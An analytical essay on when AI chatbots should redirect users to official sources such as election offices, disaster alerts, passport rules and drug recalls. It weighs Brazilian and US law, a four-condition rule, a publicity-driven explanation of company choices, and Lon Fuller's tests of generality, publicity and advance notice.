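Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes detailed rules for each election and can enforce them through the electoral courts. Its 2024 rules required campaigns to label AI-generated material and banned deepfakes. Campaigns could use chatbots to talk to voters only if they disclosed it and the chatbot didn't impersonate the candidate or another real person.

For the October 2026 election, the court also barred AI providers from recommending candidates, even if the user asks. The "leaky refusals" that NPR found in New York could have put the chatbots' makers in breach of this rule. However, the rule covers only whom to vote for and doesn't require chatbots to send users to the court's website for a polling place.

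If someone has unlawfully paid to promote a false claim on a platform, the court can order the platform to promote accurate information about it at no charge. This is a kind of compulsory redirect, but it comes only after a specific violation, and a judge decides what users see. It is therefore slow, but also much harder to abuse than a standing duty to display whatever the government publishes.

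### What American law requires

No U.S. federal law requires a chatbot or search engine to refer voters to an election office or show an evacuation order. Radio and television stations, by contrast, must carry national emergency alerts, although they can generally choose whether to carry state and local ones. Mobile networks can choose whether to join the system that sends alerts to phones.

Some states do require chatbot operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to refer users who express them to a crisis service. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both apply to companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain something like a personal relationship, but the definitions may be broad enough to cover some general-purpose products. In California, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and from July 2027 operators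 must report how many referrals they made. The duty to refer depends on what the user says in the conversation, so it is easier to define than one that would require operators to know about every flood.

A similar law for elections would raise a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to make private parties speak as well as its power to silence them. The closest precedent is *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a California notice requirement was probably unconstitutional. The state had required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that it offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number. The majority pointed out that California could have informed women itself with a public campaign.

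The notice in that case was a compulsory referral to a government service, so a law making ChatGPT link to CanIVote.org would look uncomfortably similar. Courts allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce, and the law's defenders could argue that a polling place is a plain fact. But that exception mainly covers what a business says about its own product, and voting rules can be controversial, as the 2026 fight over mail ballots showed.

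A required warning that "this chatbot may give outdated election dates" would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a required link, because the warning describes the company's own product. Disaster notices might also fare better than election notices, because the majority in *NIFLA* said it wasn't questioning the kinds of health and safety warnings the law had long allowed. A court could treat an official flood warning as one of these, though a rule that gave the government unlimited space in every answer would be harder to defend.

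Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, which suggests that search rankings have some protection. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the output of the chatbot Character.AI was speech.

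Officials can still use persuasion, as Senator Warner lawfully did in his letters to technology companies, and the government can publish better data without telling anyone to display it. But officials can't threaten a company with punishment to get the speech they want, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). If a company advertises an election safeguard that doesn't exist, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. That case would rest on the company's own promise, so a competitor that had promised voters nothing wouldn't face it.

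## General principle or ad hoc exception

Hardly any law requires a redirect, so companies mostly decide for themselves which subjects get one. So far they have concentrated on elections and large disasters. One view, universal deference, is that a chatbot should always defer to official sources, and that elections are just where companies started. Another, the four-condition rule, is that a redirect is right only under certain conditions, which elections and disasters often meet. The sceptical view, the publicity explanation, is that no principle is involved, and that companies add redirects where a mistake would embarrass them.

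Universal deference and the four-condition rule are claims about what a chatbot should do, while the publicity explanation is about why companies act as they do. Someone can therefore accept both the four-condition rule and the publicity explanation, and conclude that companies are doing the right thing in a few places for the wrong reason.

### Always deferring to officials

The case for universal deference has three premises:

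1. An official body usually knows more than a chatbot about the matters in its charge.
2. A chatbot can't reliably tell when the body is wrong.
3. Anyone who can't tell when a better-informed source is wrong will make the fewest mistakes by always accepting what it says.

The first premise is true of the Kalamazoo clerk and polling places, but "the matters in its charge" is too broad. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism and the Venezuelan council's election result both came from the body in charge, and a chatbot should not have deferred to either.

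The second premise is usually right, but some official mistakes are easy to spot. A chatbot can detect that a county page still lists the 2024 deadline, or that a court has suspended the rule described on an agency's newest page. Universal deference would require it to pass on the wrong information anyway.

The third premise doesn't help when official bodies disagree. In the dispute over overseas voters, the federal form and the states' rules were both official, so deferring to official sources wouldn't have settled which one a chatbot should follow. A defender could add that the chatbot should defer only to the body with the power to decide a question, and only on that question. This is a sensible change, but it replaces universal deference with something close to the four-condition rule.

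A better argument for universal deference is that it keeps AI companies out of politics, since a company that always repeats the official position never has to judge which governments deserve trust. But it would also let a government change what a chatbot tells the whole country by editing a web page, and the governments most eager to do this would probably be the least trustworthy.

### Four conditions for a redirect

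Under the four-condition rule, a product should redirect a user when all of the following are true:

1. A body's own decision settles the answer.
2. The answer varies by place or changes quickly.
3. A mistake would be costly and hard to undo.
4. The user can reach the source in time to act on it.

The first condition is there because nobody can work out by reasoning which building a clerk has chosen. Without it, the rule would send people with scientific questions to any agency with a page on the subject.

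The second condition picks out answers that a model is likely to get wrong from memory. Federal law fixed the date of the 2026 midterms as November 3 for the whole country, so a model shouldn't need a county website to state it. (Even this is not entirely safe, since de la Fuente and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Spark gave the date as November 4 in two answers.)

A question about a library's opening hours meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a wrong answer would only lead to a wasted trip. Without the third condition, companies would put banners on every question like that, and users would soon stop noticing them. The fourth condition is that a redirect can help. A person in a flooding garage needs to be told to go upstairs, and a link to the regional government would only delay them.

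One objection is that the rule leaves out weather forecasts. The National Weather Service doesn't determine a hurricane's path, but it still makes sense to send a coastal resident to its forecast. So meeting the four conditions is enough to justify a redirect, but it isn't required. A company would need a separate rule for expert sources.

The rule is about where the answer has to come from, so a chatbot can follow it either by showing the clerk's current record in the conversation or by linking to it. This answers another objection, that search engines and live data make the rule obsolete because a chatbot that can fetch the clerk's notice doesn't need to send anyone away.

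The vagueness of the third condition is a bigger problem. "Costly" has no fixed threshold, so a company could excuse almost any gap in its redirects by saying that a mistake would be minor. The rule is therefore most useful for comparing cases, because a company that thinks missing the registration deadline for a November election is serious can't easily say that missing the one for a June primary is minor.

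### The publicity explanation

The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. Companies add redirects where they expect mistakes to attract journalists, politicians or regulators.
2. National elections and large disasters attract far more of this attention than obscure matters in which a mistake does as much harm to the person affected.
3. If both premises are true, redirects should be common for famous events and rare elsewhere.
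4. That is roughly where companies have put them, so publicity explains the pattern better than a general rule does.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The first is the weakest, because it is about motives, and companies seldom publish those.

Brazil is a useful test. In March 2026, its electoral court restricted what chatbots could say about candidates. The court's president ranked AI among the main challenges of the election year. AFP's *Chatbots de IA geram preocupação de influência antes das eleições brasileiras* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini were still ranking candidates weeks after the restriction. On April 24, Anthropic named Brazil as the only country besides the United States where it would show an election banner in 2026.

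The timing fits the publicity explanation, but Brazil would also qualify under the four-condition rule. The country was about to hold a national election, and a single court oversees its elections, so one link could serve every voter.

The chatbots' later behaviour fits the publicity explanation less well. Across repeated tests by MPF, Brazil's federal prosecution service, the share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to about 78%, and Claude's share from 17% to 55%, although the court's rules ban such rankings. If companies were mainly trying to satisfy the court, they should have dealt with the rankings first. A sceptic could answer that a banner is easy to add and point to, while a model's behaviour is hard to change. That may well be true, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because both action and inaction then seem to support it.

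Redirecting users can also bring bad publicity, as Stoll's criticism of Democracy Works' donors showed. Staying with CanIVote.org would have been safer for OpenAI's reputation. The company instead moved to Democracy Works, whose data are more useful to voters but easier for partisans to attack. Concern about publicity may explain why OpenAI paid attention to elections, but it doesn't explain that choice very well.

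### What companies would do under each

The four-condition rule and the publicity explanation give the same result for a presidential election or a major hurricane. They differ on cases that matter to the people involved but don't make national news.

| Case | If companies followed the four-condition rule | If they followed publicity | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries, local and off-year elections | The same help as in a national election | Less help, or later help | Timed most announcements to the November midterms |
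| Elections in other countries | Help wherever they have users and a sound source | Large, closely watched countries first | Anthropic named the US and Brazil and hoped to add others |
| An evacuation in a small town | A redirect if residents can still act on it | A redirect only if the event is big news | Google decides on SOS Alerts case by case |
| Passport rules and similar matters | A redirect where all four conditions hold | No special measures | No comparable AI partnership appears to exist |

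Most of the last column fits the publicity explanation better. De la Fuente and colleagues reach a similar view of elections. They write that companies' partnerships with outside experts favour major national elections and don't do enough about unreliable answers in primary, local and off-year ones.

Voters may need the most help with small elections, where companies have provided the least. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several people said they use chatbots for races far down the ballot because the news hardly covers them. They were asking about candidates, not polling places, but official information about small elections can be as scarce as news coverage.

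Google doesn't guarantee an SOS Alert for every major crisis, but its flood alerts follow a general rule. They depend on the river's level, regardless of how much press attention the town gets. This suggests that companies can follow a general rule when they can measure the trigger.

### Gaps in data and staff

The companies could reply that they accept a general rule but can't yet apply it everywhere, which is a fair defence of some gaps. They can't show voters data that don't exist, and Democracy Works covers neither the smallest places nor other countries. To offer the same service in Kenya or Peru, a company would have to find a local partner and keep checking its work. A rule can be sound even if a company has too few staff to apply it in every case.

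But the reply works only where the data or staff are really missing, and data on American local elections have existed for some time. Democracy Works' *Comprehensive Data for Thousands of Elections* offers partners data on county, municipal and school board races nationwide, except in the smallest places. The organisation has published data on more than 14,000 federal, state and local elections since 2020. When it announced its partnership with OpenAI on May 27, it said its data included school board elections, yet the service was for "this fall", and 34 states had still to hold their primaries.

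OpenAI may have needed the summer to build and test the connection, which would be a legitimate reason for the delay. It isn't clear whether Anthropic left a gap too. Claude's banner responds to the subject of a question, so it could have appeared during the primaries, but Anthropic's April announcement doesn't give the date it was switched on. Anthropic would have less of an excuse for a gap, because its banner links to a site that already covers local elections, and it had used a similar pop-up in 2024.

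The months after the midterms should provide a better test. Keeping a working banner takes very little effort, so staff shortages can't explain removing it. If a voter asks Claude about a school board election in March 2027 and still sees TurboVote, that will be evidence for a general rule, but the publicity explanation will look much stronger if the banner is gone.

### Taxes, passports, recalls and school closures

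A principle about redirects should work on subjects that nobody had in mind when writing it.

Federal income tax returns in the United States are normally due on April 15. The date is the same for everyone and rarely moves, so a model can usually state it without help. After a disaster, though, the IRS may give people in certain counties more time. The deadline then depends on where the taxpayer lives, and someone who wrongly believes they have an extension could owe a penalty. Under the four-condition rule, a model should therefore redirect people who ask about a disaster extension, but not everyone who mentions taxes.

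Passport rules meet all four conditions more clearly. Some countries turn away visitors whose passports expire within six months, and a traveller who learns this at the airport may lose the whole trip. The destination's government decides who may enter, so a chatbot that always deferred to the office that issued the passport could send someone to an agency that only reports another country's rule. Timing also matters, because a link that would be useful a month before departure is nearly useless at the gate.

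During a drug recall, a patient may ask whether their batch is affected and whether to stop taking the pills. The manufacturer or regulator decides which batches to recall, so the chatbot should redirect the patient to the recall notice to check their batch number. Whether to stop is a medical question, and a redirect to the notice alone could do harm because stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous. The chatbot should also tell the patient to speak to a pharmacist or doctor before stopping.

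School closures are the weakest case for redirecting users. The district makes the decision, which can change early that morning, and parents can check it in a minute. But a mistake usually means a wasted drive, so the third condition, serious harm, fails on most days. An exception is a parent about to leave a young child outside a locked school in a snowstorm, which shows that a strict checklist is too rigid. The more harm a mistake could do, the less certain a company should need to be that the other conditions hold.

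Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have announced banners or data partnerships for any of these four subjects, as they have for elections. Their chatbots may still search and link to the right agency, but there seems to be no audit of how often they do. De la Fuente and colleagues warn against assuming that their election results apply to other subjects. Models can draw on statutes, official guidance, voter guides and news coverage to answer questions about voting, but less visible public services get less attention.

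The absence of passport redirects is evidence against the claim that companies already follow the four-condition rule, but not against the rule itself, since companies can fail to follow a good rule. A better reason to doubt the rule would be that it required something foolish, and in these cases it doesn't. It requires a passport redirect, a narrow tax redirect and a partial recall redirect, and mostly requires nothing for school closures.

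A more practical worry is that too many subjects would qualify. Court hearings, building permits, benefit reviews and visa appointments could all meet the conditions, and each involves hundreds or thousands of offices. No company could build a banner for every office, so if the rule is to apply beyond a few subjects, the model will usually have to find the right office itself.

### Three tests from Lon Fuller

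In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Fuller (1964) told the story of Rex, a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarizes the first failure as having no rules at all, so that Rex must decide every issue ad hoc. He can also fail by not telling people the rules, or by making rules that apply to the past. These failures give three tests for distinguishing a rule from a series of one-off decisions: whether it is general, whether it is public and whether it was announced in advance.

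Fuller was writing about governments, which can punish people. A banner only offers a link, so a company that fails the tests hasn't wronged anyone in the way that a king with secret laws has. The tests are still useful because voters, election offices and researchers make plans that depend on what a chatbot will do. For example, a clerk who knows that ChatGPT will show live polling places on election day knows that a mistake in the record could appear there.

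#### Whether the rule is general

Claude's banner appears for anyone who asks about registration or polling places on Claude.ai, but it covers only elections in two countries that Anthropic chose. A particular choice like this can still pass the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) notes that no legal system can work without particular orders, and quotes Joseph Raz's view that "open and relatively stable general rules" should guide them. A banner for Brazil would pass if Anthropic had published a rule for choosing countries and Brazil met it. Anthropic hasn't given such a rule, and has said only that it will look to expand the banner to elections elsewhere.

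Google's flood alerts clearly follow a general rule, because the warning level applies to every river the service covers. Its SOS Alerts are closer to ad hoc decisions, the first failure of Lon Fuller's King Rex, because nobody can predict whether a given crisis will get one.

#### Whether companies announced it beforehand

The voting calendar was known in advance. The Federal Election Commission's *2026 Congressional Primary Election Dates in Chronological Order* listed tentative dates as of November 20, 2025. In January, Roll Call's *2026 congressional midterm calendar* (2026) gave the schedule from the first contests on March 3 to Delaware's primary 196 days later. The table compares the companies' announcements with the dates in Ballotpedia's *Voter registration deadlines, 2026*. It counts registration as closed only if a state no longer accepted it by any method.

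| Date in 2026 | Announcement | States that had held their primaries | States where registration for November had closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Anthropic plans a banner for the midterms | 5 | 0 |
| May 27 | OpenAI plans to add Democracy Works data in the fall | 16 | 0 |
| September 9 | Google is adding election data to its AI products | 49 | 0 |
| October 20 | OpenAI says its Democracy Works data are live | 50 | 24 |

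Anthropic and Google passed the test for the November election because both made their announcements before any state's registration deadline. Google's announcement came too late for the primaries. Every state except Delaware had already held its primary, and Delaware's deadline to register for the primary had passed. New Hampshire and Rhode Island had voted the day before the announcement.

OpenAI's record is mixed. It announced the plan in May, early enough for anyone following the subject. But by October 20, when it reported that the data were live, registration had closed in 24 states, including Texas, Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and NPR had reported two weeks earlier that midterm voting was under way. OpenAI gave no start date, so the data may have gone live some days before its report. They could still help people in those 24 states find a polling place, but not register.

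A late redirect is only less useful, whereas the retroactive laws Fuller criticized can punish people for something that was legal when they did it. A voter who asked ChatGPT about registration in September still got an answer based on web search.

#### Whether the terms are public

Companies publish the outline of their partnerships: who supplies the information and which kinds of questions each feature covers. Democracy Works also says that some platforms answer from its data, some send voters to a site such as TurboVote, and some do both.

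The 2026 announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Democracy Works don't include a price, an end date or a deadline for correcting mistakes. For election results, however, Particle's *OpenAI Secures AP Vote Counts to Fight AI Election Misinformation* reports that OpenAI has licensed AP's data through the 2028 US elections. If that is right, OpenAI has committed to more than one news cycle, which is some evidence against the publicity explanation.

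The price may be a legitimate business secret, but the correction deadline is not, because a clerk who moves a polling place on election morning needs to know whether ChatGPT will show the change in ten minutes or ten hours.

### Exceptions with a stated end

An election redirect could fail Fuller's test of generality and still be defensible. Fuller thought general rules don't suit every task of government, and that some tasks call for something more like management. Helping voters through an election season is arguably such a task. It needs extra staff for a few months, and a company that can't do it well for every small election might reasonably do it only for a large one.

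Such an exception seems legitimate if the company discloses which elections it covers and why, when the service starts and ends, and what users will get afterwards. The dates have to follow the voting calendar rather than news coverage. The Kansas Secretary of State's *2026 General Election Dates* lists October 13 as the registration deadline, October 14 as the first day advance voting could begin, and December 1 as the deadline for the state to certify the results. An exception for Kansas should therefore begin well before October 13 and last until certification.

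Election day would be too early to end a redirect, because some voters still have deadlines after it. Some Arizona voters could fix a signature problem until November 8. Louisiana had another election on December 12, and Ballotpedia lists November 21 as the last day to register for it online. A company that switched off its redirect on the night of November 3 would have helped people watching the results, but not voters who still needed to fix a signature or register.

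None of the 2026 plans fully meets this standard. The companies named the elections, and OpenAI gave a rough season. But they didn't explain why these elections deserved help that others didn't, or say when the help would end, though a paragraph would have been enough to do both.

One could reasonably object that openness does nothing for the people left out. If a company explains why it ignores school board elections, voters in those elections are no better informed about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about law, that well-formed rules can still be unjust. Publishing the exception does let people object to it, and it warns those voters not to expect a banner. But if the service proves cheap to run all year, the case for ending it becomes very weak, even if the company announced the end date openly.

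### What a model should do without a banner

Most questions that meet the four conditions will never have a banner. For example, a resident of a town of 3,000 people might ask a chatbot, "When is the vote on the school budget, and can I still register?" The town is probably too small for Democracy Works' database, and there may be no reporter covering the vote.

The model can still apply the four-condition rule by itself. It should ask which town the resident means, unless the resident has already shared a location. Then it should work out who sets the date, which might be the school district, the town or the county, and search for that body's current notice. Its answer should give the date, name the office and say when the notice was published. If the resident has only a day left to register, the office's phone number should come first.

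There is some evidence that models can do part of this. In tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, mostly run without election banners, government sources made up 60% of the 9,757 citations in answers to ordinary voting questions, and civic nonprofits another 25%. So models often cite appropriate sources without being told to, at least on a subject with plenty of official material.

But the same models are overconfident about recently changed rules, which suggests trusting their judgement more on whom to ask than on the deadline. A model that names the school district and tells the user it can't find this year's date is more useful than one that infers the date from last year's vote.

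A model can decide cases one at a time without repeating Rex's first failure if, like a judge, it applies a rule that people can read. Ancient writers on law accepted that some cases need a judge's sense of fairness, but wanted judges to use it sparingly. A company could publish the four conditions, or better ones, and train its models to apply them. Outsiders could then ask a model about a few hundred obscure matters, from passport rules to budget votes in small towns, and count how often it correctly identified the body that decides the matter.

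The model should also avoid redirecting users unnecessarily. A student who asks how school budgets work should get an explanation rather than a link to a district office. Even the resident with the budget vote may not need to leave the conversation if the model finds a current notice and quotes it correctly. If it can find only last year's notice, it should identify it as last year's and give the resident the number to call.
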